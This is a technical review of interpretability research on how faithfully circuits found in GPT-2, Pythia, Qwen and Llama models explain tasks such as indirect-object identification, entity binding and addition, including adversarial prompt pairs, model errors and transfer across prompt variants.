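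A method can easily get high overlap by choosing the same edges for every task, so Wu and colleagues also checked faithfulness. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, with no consistent advantage. On GPT-2 XL, CEAP reached good scores with smaller circuits for nearly all the subject-verb templates, but the results for IOI and greater-than were inconclusive. The evidence for less variation between samples comes from the experiment, since the theorem covers only the ranking of branches for one pair of prompts. So some of the instability researchers had seen with EAP-IG came from the scoring formula and not from the model.

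### Different edges that do the same job

If two samples give different edges, one of the circuits might be wrong, or both might work. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this on a copying task in which the prompt contains a sequence of tokens such as A B C D and later repeats A B C, and the model has to produce D. Only the choice of tokens varies across the five conditions. Four conditions each use tokens from one frequency band, from rare to common in the model's training data, and the fifth samples tokens in proportion to their frequency. Three ACDC searches per condition in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits.

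The models seem to copy rare and common tokens in similar ways, although circuits from different bands had different edges and those from rare tokens were larger. Edges found only with one band's tokens improved performance on the other bands too. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also left the copying intact.

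To check whether the tests were too weak to detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules, one for copying from the prompt and one for answering from memory. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components, and the same tests detected that difference. On the copying task, the tests could have missed an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model.

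The result also depends on ablating single edges. When the test kept every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points, because this included many edges that the search had rejected. A researcher who evaluates circuits this way could conclude that a circuit works on new prompts when its listed edges alone do not.

The prompt sample also matters little compared with the researcher's choices in the analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part. Two combinations chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. Holding the prompt sample fixed reduced this only to 73.1%, while holding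 the evaluation metric fixed reduced it to 59.4%.

Mahale disputes that circuits with different edges are interchangeable, because the circuits' behaviour agreed barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But these circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges and came from different search methods and ablations. Their disagreement is therefore weak evidence about two circuits of similar size found with the same settings on different samples, which is the case *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* covers.

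### The worst prompts in a million pairs

A circuit can be faithful on average and still fail badly on some prompts. To find out how badly, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) tested published circuits for IOI, greater-than and the docstring task. For each task they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, which gave a million pairs. They then ran the circuit on each pair with resample ablation and computed the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

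They paired the prompts freely, so a clean prompt about a basketball at the house can get its replacement activations from a prompt about a drink in the garden. In the original datasets, the two IOI prompts in a pair have the same place and object and differ only in their names. Free pairing makes the test much harder, so they also ran a version with pairs matched as in the original datasets.

| Circuit | Mean KL, free pairs | Maximum KL, free pairs | Mean KL, matched pairs | Maximum KL, matched pairs |
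|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

A KL divergence of 5.15 means that, on a typical token the model would choose, the circuit's probability is about 170 times lower than the model's. At 0.59, it is only 1.8 times lower. Most of the IOI circuit's poor average therefore seems to come from the pairing. The two tests may also have differed in wording, since all ten of the worst IOI prompts listed for free pairs use "went to the" and all ten for matched pairs use "had a lot of fun at the".

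The argument for free pairing is that the published explanation of IOI gives no role to the place or the object, so it shouldn't matter if the rest of the model is processing different ones. Free pairing is a fair test of the explanation as people usually state it. But the paper that introduced the circuit tested it with the rest of the sentence held fixed, and never claimed that the circuit could do the task while the other components were processing a different place or object.

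In the worst free pair, the clean prompt was "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", and the model's top answer was "Tiffany". In the corrupted prompt, Samuel and Adam went to the garden and Daniel gave a drink to someone. The circuit's top answer was "them", which fits the corrupted prompt well but the clean prompt poorly. Similarly, seven of the ten worst docstring pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which contained an argument called "file". The circuit usually predicted "file" on these pairs even though the word wasn't in the clean prompt. In these cases, the replacement activations overwhelmed the circuit's own computation.

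Matched pairs rule out that explanation for the object and place, and the failures in these pairs look different. On a prompt in which Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen, the circuit answered "Jacob", repeating the subject, which it is supposed to avoid. Failures like this are rare. The divergence was below 2.5 for 99% of matched IOI pairs, but the maximum was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean.

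uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts mention a "kiss" or a "necklace", and they suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit may become active in romantic contexts. Six of the ten worst free pairs and seven of the ten worst matched pairs contain one of these two words, from a list of only eight objects. Ten examples are too few to establish a pattern, especially as one prompt about a kiss accounts for four of the worst free pairs. Grouping all million pairs by object gave stronger support, with "kiss" and "necklace" doing particularly badly in the highest percentiles. But "basketball" appears in the other four worst free pairs, including the very worst, so romance can't be the whole story.

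The greater-than circuit held up much better. Even on its ten worst free pairs, its top answer matched the model's. These prompts have late start years, such as 1694, which leave few valid continuations. The replacement activations come from corrupted prompts with years ending in 01, where almost every continuation is valid. They would spread the circuit's probability over too many years, producing a large divergence without changing the top answer.

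### Prompts that the model gets wrong

KL divergence doesn't distinguish a circuit that is less confident than the model from one that gives a different answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, compared the circuit's answers directly with the model's, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. On a prompt the model gets wrong, the circuit counts as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer.

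GPT-2 small got 884 of their 100,000 IOI test prompts wrong. The prompts came from the usual 15 templates in both name orders, and none had been in the discovery set. With mean ablation, the results were:

| IOI circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original manual circuit | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
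| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

With only two candidate answers, a circuit that fails to reproduce the model's error gives the correct name. The manual circuit is right on about 85% of the prompts that the model gets wrong. The model rarely makes errors, so these disagreements barely affect averages over all prompts. The manual circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, and its normalised faithfulness is 0.956.

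This is acceptable in a circuit meant only to contain the parts that help performance, but not in one meant to explain everything the model does on these prompts. The objective in all three automatic searches was to match the model's full output, right or wrong, so the gap can't come from an objective that rewards correct answers.

The gap between how often a circuit matches the model's correct answers and how often it matches its errors varies with the ablation and the task. With resample ablation, the manual circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but its agreement on correct prompts fell to about 91%. On the docstring task, an EAP-IG circuit tested with mean ablation matched 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. So circuits don't always match correct answers better than errors, although the docstring circuit is still not a good one, because it missed about a third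 of each.

#### Giving errors more weight in the search

One possible cause is that errors are rare in the discovery set. The IOI set had 135 errors among 13,000 prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving errors half of the total weight in ACDC's objective. Average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, and agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Using a discovery set with 500 errors and 500 correct prompts gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct prompts.

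At GPT-2 small's error rate, the reweighted search would recover only about 245 errors on 100,000 prompts, while losing agreement on more than 7,600 correct answers.

The rarity of wrong answers can't explain the gap on every task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the model Gemma-2 2B gave wrong answers to 38.4% of the questions used to find circuits. Yet a circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct choices and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

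#### Comparing equally close decisions

When a model makes an error, it usually prefers the wrong answer only slightly, so even a small difference between the circuit and the model can flip the answer. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues matched errors with prompts that the model answered correctly and on which the strength of its preference was within 0.1 logits. They found matches for 805 of the 884 IOI errors.

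The manual circuit agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and 14.8% of the matched errors. The circuit leans towards the correct name, whereas random noise would flip both kinds of close decision about equally often. The parts left out of the circuit must therefore, taken together, push the model towards the wrong name on these prompts. The gap remained for every IOI circuit and ablation tested, though it was much smaller for EAP-IG with resample ablation, which agreed with the model on 73.4% of the correct prompts and 51.8% of the errors.

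On multiple-choice questions, the same control often removed much of the gap. For Llama-3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge, a circuit with 2% of the edges agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers, 54.9% of errors, and only 46.7% of the matched correct answers. In this case, agreement was lower on errors than on all correct answers because errors tended to be close decisions.

#### Adding back what the IOI circuit left out

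Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts of the manual IOI circuit. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each one attention head at one type of token position, and searched for a set that reproduced more of the model's errors without losing many correct answers. They used 42,584 prompts for the search and 17,416 to choose among the results, then fixed the choice and tested it on 26,000 held-out prompts. The model got 225 of the held-out prompts wrong.

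The chosen extension, with 63 additions, raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct prompts from 99.34% to 98.93%. It recovered 137 errors and lost 106 correct answers, a net gain of 31. On a further 5,200 prompts, the loss on correct answers was 0.85 percentage points, above the search's limit of 0.5 points. With resample ablation, the extension raised agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% on errors and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct prompts.

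Two controls suggest that the specific additions matter. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the model's errors. The other control added no heads but shifted the circuit's output towards the repeated name until it lost as many correct answers as the extension did, and this reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The extension therefore makes the circuit fail on the prompts the model gets wrong, rather than just fail more often.

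Some of the restored heads carry information about the object. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with that from a prompt about a snack, the extended circuit switched back to the correct name on 107 of the 137 recovered errors. For 68 of these, the correction disappeared when they held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, so in those cases the object affected how strongly the model suppresses the repeated name. They don't know which property of the object is responsible, but this is a plausible way for a word like "kiss" or "basketball" to affect a task that, according to the three-step algorithm, depends only on names.

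The extension's drawback is a much larger circuit. The manual circuit has 26 heads, each at one type of position, and the extension brings the total to 89. A reader who wants a short explanation of IOI may reasonably prefer the manual circuit, but it doesn't explain the model's mistakes.

### Scores that divide by a small effect

Some of the worst reported scores are less worrying than they look because they come from dividing by a model effect close to zero. For one subject-verb template in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found that the circuit's score was close to 1 on most prompts but differed from 1 by 20 on one prompt. They had searched for a separate circuit on every prompt, so this outlier couldn't have come from averaging edge scores over prompts that need different edges.

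The gap between circuit and model, before dividing by the model's effect, usually grew with that effect, although on greater-than it first rose and then fell. Division is only part of their explanation. They also found that when the model's effect is larger on one prompt than on another, most of the extra comes from the most important edges, while the contributions of minor edges change little. A circuit made of the main edges therefore leaves out a larger share of the model's effect on weak prompts. Suppose the main edges contribute 3.6 and the minor ones 0.4 on a strong prompt, and 0.3 and 0.2 on a weak one. The circuit misses 10% of the effect on the strong prompt and 40% on the weak one, although the gap before division is smaller on the weak prompt (0.2 instead of 0.4).

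Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects over all prompts before dividing, so that prompts with tiny effects can't dominate the result. This matches most searches, which also add up edge scores over prompts. The method works well for comparing circuits by their average faithfulness, but it gives the least weight to the prompts on which the model is closest to changing its answer.

The argument also doesn't apply to the other evidence of failure on single prompts, because neither KL divergence nor checking whether the circuit and the model chose the same name involves dividing by the model's effect. When the decision is close, a small gap between the circuit and the model can change which name is chosen. If the main edges contribute 0.3 logits towards the correct name and the omitted ones contribute 0.5 towards the wrong one, the model gives the wrong name and the circuit gives the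 right one, although the gap between them is only 0.5 logits.

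## Does the IOI circuit still work when the prompt is altered?

The standard IOI templates always mention the subject twice and the indirect object once, so a model can find the answer by picking the name that doesn't repeat, as the three-step algorithm does. If both names repeat, the algorithm can't determine the answer. GPT-2 small and the published circuit both still tend to choose the right name on such prompts, but the circuit favours it by a much wider margin.

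Nainani and colleagues found this in November 2024, in what appears to be the first close test of the circuit outside its original format. A few months earlier, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had looked for the circuit's worst failures within that format and predicted that small changes to the prompts would cause larger ones. Later studies extended the question to other wordings and tasks. Franco and colleagues found that attention heads receive different signals on ABBA and BABA prompts.

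### The first prompts with both names repeated

Wang and colleagues had already written prompts of this kind in 2022, to see whether knowing the circuit would help them make the model fail. If the model tells the two names apart by detecting a repeat, a second mention of Mary should make it suppress her name too. So they put a sentence about Mary in the middle of the prompt, as in "John and Mary went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to". They used five such sentences, all chosen to be unrelated to the rest of the prompt. As a control, they put John's name in the extra sentence instead.

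| Prompts | Average logit difference | Probability of the correct name | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about the subject (John) | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about the indirect object (Mary) | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

The prediction was partly right. The extra "Mary" reduced the model's logit difference by about two thirds and made errors about 30 times as common. But the model still predicted "Mary" on more than three quarters of the prompts. If it had relied only on repetition, which no longer distinguished the two names, it would have been wrong about half the time.

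The control makes it unlikely that the extra sentence caused the damage just by lengthening the prompt. But the control is imperfect because its third "John" gives the model more evidence that John is the repeated name, which could hide some harm from the added length. A sentence about neither person would have separated the two effects.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand how the model processes them. But they noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". The original analysis didn't cover this case, because neither the ordinary prompts nor the ABC prompts contain a second "Mary". Wang and colleagues left the circuit's behaviour on such prompts to future work.

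### DoubleIO and TripleIO

Nainani and colleagues tested the circuit itself on two variants of the task. The subject still appears twice, but the indirect object appears twice before the blank in DoubleIO prompts and three times in TripleIO prompts. For example, a DoubleIO prompt might add the words "Mary was happy" to the John-and-Mary sentence, just before John gives the drink, and a TripleIO prompt would include "Mary" once more before the last clause. The answer to both is "Mary".

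On the DoubleIO example, the first step of the algorithm lists the names John, Mary, Mary and John. The second step removes every name that occurs more than once, so no names are left for the third step to output. If each repeat only lowered a name's score instead, John and Mary would tie on DoubleIO. On TripleIO, Mary's score would be lower, so the model would answer "John".

Wang and colleagues describe the task as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause. A model that followed this grammatical rule would get all of these prompts right, because that name is Mary however often the prompt mentions her. The rule and the three-step algorithm always give the same answer on ordinary prompts, so only altered prompts can distinguish them.

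Nainani and colleagues ran the model and the unchanged circuit on 200 prompts of each kind. They measured faithfulness as the plain ratio of the two logit differences.

| Measure | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 3.484 | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3.119 | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Faithfulness | 0.895 | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The model's behavior matches neither rule exactly. Its logit difference stays positive, which is better than the three-step algorithm could achieve. But each extra mention removes a good part of that difference, whereas under the grammatical rule extra mentions shouldn't matter.

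The wording of the extra text seems to matter as well as the number of mentions. Wang and colleagues' prompts mention each name twice, as DoubleIO prompts do, but the two studies used different sentences. The model's average was 1.23 on Wang and colleagues' prompts and 2.118 on DoubleIO, a gap about as large as the one between DoubleIO and TripleIO. The three-step algorithm doesn't explain why one sentence about Mary should confuse the model more than another.

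### Why beating the model counts against the circuit

On TripleIO prompts, the circuit favors the correct answer much more strongly than GPT-2 small does. This counts against the circuit as an explanation of what GPT-2 small does, although the same result would be a success if the aim were to build a small network that identifies indirect objects.

A logit difference converts directly into a ratio of probabilities. On a TripleIO prompt where the logit differences equal the averages in the table, the model would give "Mary" about 3.4 times the probability of "John", and the circuit would give "Mary" about 24 times the probability. The extra mentions of Mary reduce the model's logit difference by almost two thirds, but someone who studied only the circuit would conclude that they do little harm, and would probably expect very few errors. Wang and colleagues measured an error rate of 23.4% on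 prompts where the model's average logit difference was about the same as it is on TripleIO.

Most of the rise in the faithfulness score comes from the model getting worse. From DoubleIO to TripleIO, the model's logit difference fell by 42%, while the circuit's rose by 17%. If the circuit's logit difference had stayed at 2.722, its faithfulness on TripleIO would still have been 2.22. The extra mentions lower the model's logit difference but not the circuit's, so the circuit must be missing whatever causes the drop.

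The type of ablation can also produce a score above 1, as Miller and colleagues found on ordinary prompts. But in this experiment the circuit scored below 1 on ordinary prompts, and its score rose above 1 when the prompts were altered.

### S2 hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's advantage to a mechanism they call S2 hacking. S2 is the usual label for the second mention of the subject, the second "John" in these examples.

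To isolate the published circuit, the experimenter lets each head run only at its own token position and ablates it everywhere else. In the DoubleIO example, the following heads remain:

| Token | Heads still running in the isolated circuit |
|---|---|
| "and", just after the first "John" | previous token heads |
| second "Mary" | none |
| second "John" | duplicate token heads and induction heads |
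| final "to" | S-inhibition heads and all the name mover heads |

No heads run at the second "Mary" because the original prompts never had one. The consequences are easiest to follow through four heads. (Researchers number heads by layer and then by place within the layer, starting from zero, so 3.0 is the first head in the fourth layer.)

Head 3.0 is a duplicate token head. In the full model, it marks both names as repeats, at the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, ablation removes its output at the second "Mary", so it marks only "John" as a repeat.

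Heads 5.5 and 5.9 are induction heads, though Wang and colleagues called 5.9 "fuzzy" because it also attends to some less relevant tokens. In the full model, these heads can respond to both repeated names, but in the circuit they too run only at the second "John".

In the full model, head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, attends from the end of the prompt to both repeated names, so the name mover heads receive signals against Mary as well as John. In the circuit, only the second "John" carries a signal that a name has repeated, so head 8.6 attends mostly to that token and passes on a signal against only John. The name mover heads then copy "Mary" with little suppression.

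This also explains why the circuit's logit difference is so large. The circuit depends heavily on its S-inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues removed all four, the logit difference on ordinary prompts fell to 0.24. If these heads suppress only John, that is nearly enough for the circuit to predict Mary.

Nainani and colleagues describe the bias towards John as passing from head 3.0 to heads 5.5 and 5.9, and from there to 8.6. The step to 8.6 fits earlier evidence from Wang and colleagues, who found that 5.5 affects what the S-inhibition heads copy and that 5.9 affects where they attend. The step from 3.0 to 5.5 and 5.9 is doubtful. Head 3.0 writes its signal at the second "John", where it could most easily influence the induction heads through their queries. Wang and colleagues looked for heads that influence those queries and found no significant effect, although they looked only at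 ordinary prompts. S2 hacking doesn't depend on this step, because the ablation confines the induction heads to the second "John" whether or not 3.0 influences them.

The circuit's advantage from "S2 hacking" comes from the way it is tested. The experimenter labels one token as the second mention of the subject and leaves the duplicate token heads running only there. On an ordinary prompt, this gives the circuit no extra information, because John is the only repeated name and the heads would detect no duplicate anywhere else. On a DoubleIO prompt, two names repeat, and the label determines which of them the circuit suppresses. If the experimenter had left the same heads running at the second "Mary" and ablated them at the second "John", the circuit would probably have answered "John".

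The circuit's right answers on these variants are weak evidence that it has a general procedure for finding the indirect object, because the full model has to determine which repeat matters, while the test specifies this for the circuit. A circuit that doesn't distinguish between token positions would avoid this particular problem, because head 3.0 would still run at the second "Mary".

### Circuits for the two variants

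Nainani and colleagues next looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. They added missing paths to the published circuit, and they also repeated the path patching on the variants. In both cases, they ended up with the same 26 heads, and the only additions were edges that bring more input to those heads.

| Variant | Edges added | Edge overlap with the published circuit | Faithfulness of the published circuit | Faithfulness of the new circuit |
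|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 10 | 91.7% | 1.285 | 0.765 |
| TripleIO | 20 | 84.6% | 2.586 | 0.778 |

The paper's text gives the last two scores as 0.77 and 0.79. The overlaps imply that the published circuit has 110 edges by this count, since 110/120 is 91.7% and 110/130 is 84.6%. Each extra mention of Mary therefore adds ten edges. Both new circuits contain every edge of the published circuit, so each one's overlap is also its Jaccard index with the published circuit.

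The new edges make the circuit worse at the task. On DoubleIO, they lower the logit difference from 2.722 to about 1.62, which corresponds to a faithfulness of 0.765. On TripleIO, the logit difference falls from 3.174 to about 0.95. These drops are expected if the published circuit did well only because it ignored the extra mentions.

The new circuit for TripleIO is much more faithful than the published circuit, but the one for DoubleIO is only slightly more faithful. On TripleIO, the published circuit overshot the model by 1.95 logits, while the new one falls short by 0.27. On DoubleIO, the published circuit overshot by 0.60 and the new one falls short by 0.50, so its score is barely closer to a perfect 1. The best reason to prefer the new DoubleIO circuit is that it includes the detection of the second "Mary", which is known to happen in the model.

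Both new circuits also miss more of the model's logit difference on their own prompts (between 22% and 24%) than the published circuit misses on ordinary ones (about 10%). The missing part must come from components outside the 26 heads, or from connections between those heads that the new circuits lack.

### Name order and head 2.2

Nainani and colleagues also examined the effect of name order in connection with head 2.2. Head 2.2 is one of the two previous token heads, which copy information about a name onto the next token for the induction heads to use.

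The order of the names determines which token follows the first mention of each. In a BABA prompt, which starts with "When John and Mary went", "and" follows "John" and "went" follows "Mary". In an ABBA prompt, the names are swapped. Only John's name repeats in an ordinary prompt, so the induction heads need the output of the previous token heads only at the token after the first "John". When Mary's name repeats too, the induction heads can also use this output at the token after her first mention, but the published circuit doesn't include the previous token heads there.

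In tests by Wang and colleagues, removing head 2.2 alone cut the circuit's logit difference on ordinary prompts from 3.10 to 2.28. Removing the other previous token head, 4.11, cut it to 1.75. A change in where these heads are needed could therefore noticeably affect the score. Miller and colleagues found that name order already affects the circuit's score on ordinary prompts.

### How strong is the evidence for reuse?

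Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because the model reuses all of the circuit's components and mechanisms and only adds inputs. This is a reasonable description of the heads. GPT-2 small could have used quite different heads when both names repeat, but they found no sign that it does. S2 hacking also makes sense only if the duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads do much the same job at the second "Mary" as at the second "John".

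The circuit that Wang and colleagues published, a set of heads at particular positions, did not match the model's behavior on either prompt variant. On TripleIO, its logit difference was more than two and a half times the model's. A researcher who had only this circuit could have predicted that the same heads would matter on the new prompts, but not how the model would score.

The edge overlap is also weaker evidence of reuse than it looks. The search starts with 110 edges and only adds to them, so the overlap stays high unless it adds many. With 10 additions, the overlap is 110 out of 120, or 91.7%, even if some of the old edges do nothing on the new prompts. Repeating the path patching is a better check because it works backwards from the model's output and doesn't assume the old circuit. Its results support the claim that the heads are reused more strongly than they support the exact percentages.

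Eight of the 26 heads are backup name movers. Their reuse is weak evidence that the circuit still works, because Wang and colleagues chose them with an arbitrary cut-off and reported that the exact choice makes no significant difference to the circuit's behaviour. They also showed that a circuit can score high on faithfulness and still be incomplete. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers matched the model about as closely as the full circuit did on ordinary prompts, but it did much worse when they removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and compared the results. Other heads may therefore matter on the variants, even with a faithfulness of 0.77.

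The experiment was also small. Two hundred prompts per variant are probably enough for a rough average, but a failure that affects one prompt in a thousand would have about an 82% chance of not appearing among them. The results also come only from GPT-2 small, and the circuit's reuse there may not carry over to a model that does the task differently. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger version, they found that some of the heads that directly affected the answer didn't attend to either name.

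Both variants also change the prompt in the same way, by mentioning the answer more often. The sentence structure can otherwise stay much the same, and the last clause still has John giving something to Mary. Extra text before that clause also moves the second "John" further from the first. Wang and colleagues suspected that the position signal mostly encodes this distance, because the signal still worked when they took it from prompts with longer openings but the same distance between the two mentions of John. The variants may therefore change two things the circuit depends on, and the averages don't show how much each contributes to the model's difficulty.

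## Does a circuit found on one wording work on another?

To learn whether circuits usually still work when the wording changes, researchers need to test many wordings, several tasks and more than one model, not only DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts. Early checks of this kind, on greater-than and arithmetic prompts, were mostly qualitative. For example, Hanna, Liu and Variengien concluded in 2023 that GPT-2 small uses its greater-than mechanism in a range of contexts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared greater-than prompts about years with ones about prices. Restoring the contribution of two attention heads, 9.1 and 10.7, raised GPT-2 small's logit difference by 0.32 on the year prompts and 0.40 on the price prompts, but not on any of ten other tasks.

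### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 32 variants of four tasks: 7 for IOI, 17 for entity binding, 5 for addition and 3 for sequence completion. Each variant keeps the task but changes the syntax, complexity (such as the number of people) or domain (the kind of words that fill the slots). They made 600 discovery prompts and 200 held-out test prompts per variant, and used three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

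The IOI variants all start from the sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink.

| IOI variant | What changes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | Mary's name comes first | Mary |
| BABA | John's name comes first | Mary |
| Two-person | a mixture of ABBA and BABA prompts | Mary |
| Passive | the prompt ends "John was given a drink by" | Mary |
| Filler | "Mary was talking on the phone" comes before the last clause | Mary |
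| Three-person | Sam comes too, and John and Mary give him the drink | Sam |
| Letter | "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names | Y |

The filler variant repeats the answer's name, as DoubleIO does. The passive variant changes the roles as well as the grammar, with Mary now giving the drink to John. Its right answer is still the name that doesn't repeat, so a model could use the same procedure.

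In all the entity binding variants, the model has to say what one of several boxes contains. The variants change the length of the list (two to eight objects), the position of the correct object in a list of eight, the punctuation, or the box labels.

For each variant, Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG and kept the top 5% of edges, about 1,600 in GPT-2 small. They then scored each circuit on the test prompts of other variants, using normalised faithfulness. They took the replacement activations from corrupted versions of those test prompts. These activations still carry the test prompts' syntax, which makes the test easier to pass.

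### When a transfer counts as a failure

Write C_i for the circuit found on variant i, D_j for the test prompts of variant j, and f for faithfulness. The shortfall when the circuit moves from i to j is

shortfall(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

The shortfall compares a circuit found on another variant with the circuit found on variant j, on the same prompts. So a variant doesn't produce a shortfall just because every circuit scores badly on it.

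Some shortfall will appear by chance, because 200 test prompts are only a sample. To estimate how much, Rai and colleagues resampled a variant's test set twice with replacement, scored the variant's own circuit on both versions, and recorded the difference, repeating this 2,000 times. The noise floor is the 95th percentile of these differences, and a transfer fails only if its shortfall exceeds the larger of the two variants' floors. The median floor was 0.056.

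GPT-2 small's results for name order show how the rule works:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on ABBA | Faithfulness on BABA |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| BABA | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The circuits for these two wordings transfer in only one direction, from BABA to ABBA. On ABBA prompts, the BABA circuit scores 0.55 and the ABBA circuit scores 0.59, a shortfall of 0.04, which is small enough to count as a success. On BABA prompts, the ABBA circuit scores 0.52 and the BABA circuit scores 0.85. That shortfall of 0.33 is a clear failure, since the noise floors for IOI in this model range from 0.031 to 0.096. The ABBA circuit does nearly as well on BABA prompts as on its own, but it fails because the BABA circuit does so much better there.

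The noise floor includes variation from the choice of test prompts but not from the choice of discovery prompts, so a shortfall just above the floor is only weak evidence that the circuit works less well on another wording.

### Results for 136 pairs

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants that differ in only one respect. They excluded tasks that a model does badly, and one pair whose noise floor was about 1.22 because its empty circuit scored almost the same as the full model.

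| Task | Pairs | Both directions transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways, but pairs rarely fail in both directions. About three quarters of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect it. Of the remaining pairs, 15 transfer both ways, 16 one way and 4 not at all.

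On IOI, circuits found on prompts with names failed on prompts with letters in place of names, and vice versa, in all three models. The only other two-way failure was between three-person and filler prompts in Llama. Name order mattered less in Qwen, where the ABBA and BABA circuits each worked on the other's prompts. In GPT-2 small and Llama, the BABA circuit worked on ABBA prompts, but not the reverse.

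The largest drop in entity binding came from changing which object the prompt asks about. In Qwen, the circuit for the first object in the list scored between 0.68 and 0.89 on prompts about objects one to seven, but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth and last, where the eighth object's own circuit scored 0.93. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the appendix has 0.80.) All three complete failures in entity binding also involve the eighth position, so the end of the list may be a special case for these models.

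Sequence completion gives the opposite result. Each prompt repeats a list of names but stops before the last one, which the model has to supply. In the easiest variant, the last name shown is enough to determine the next. In the other two, two different names have followed that name earlier in the prompt, so the model must look two or three names back. Circuits transferred between all three variants in every model.

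Addition was nearly as stable in Llama, the only model that could do it under these conditions. No shortfall was larger than 0.03, whether the prompt was "10 + 50 =" or a question in words. Two pairs still count as one-way transfers because the noise floors for addition are so low. Those failures may be statistically real, but they are too small to matter for most purposes.

### Why a circuit might transfer in only one direction

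Rai and colleagues suggest two explanations for one-way transfer. The mechanism for one variant may include everything required for the other, or the two mechanisms may differ but share some parts.

In all three models, the IOI circuit found on three-person prompts also worked on two-person prompts, but the two-person circuit failed on three-person prompts. In Llama, for example, the two-person circuit scored 0.57 on three-person prompts, compared with 0.98 for the three-person circuit. A natural explanation is that the three-person circuit includes the mechanism needed for two-person prompts. A mechanism that can rule out two names can presumably rule out one, but the reverse needn't be true.

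Partly shared mechanisms would better explain the name-order results. Although one name mover head's signals depend on the order, Franco and colleagues found other heads that work the same way in ABBA and BABA prompts. At head 5.9, the signals for the two orders matched almost one to one. A circuit that contains the shared heads could do reasonably well on the other order even if it lacks some parts needed for that order.

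A one-way result can also arise because one of the two circuits is poor. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on its own prompts. Circuits from the other six list lengths scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on those prompts, so they all counted as transferring, while the three-object circuit fell well short on every other length. This circuit produced six of the 86 one-way results, and those six are little evidence that Qwen handles three objects differently from four.

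IOI in GPT-2 small has a similar problem. The BABA circuit scored higher than the home circuit on two-person, filler, passive and three-person prompts, and came within 0.06 of it on ABBA and letter prompts. All these scores are below 1, so a higher score means a closer match to the model. On passive prompts, the BABA circuit scored 0.85 and the passive circuit scored 0.52, so the search on passive prompts missed a circuit of the same size that matched the model much better on those prompts.

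The rule also treats a higher score as better even above 1, the score for a perfect match with the model. In Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, while the circuit for lists of two scored 1.11. The rule counts this as a successful transfer, although the eight-object circuit overshoots the model by nearly 100%. On prompts about the third object, the eighth object's circuit scored 0.96 and the third object's own circuit scored 1.08. The rule counts this as a failure, although 0.96 is closer to 1. Judging circuits by their distance from 1 would move pairs between the three groups in both directions.

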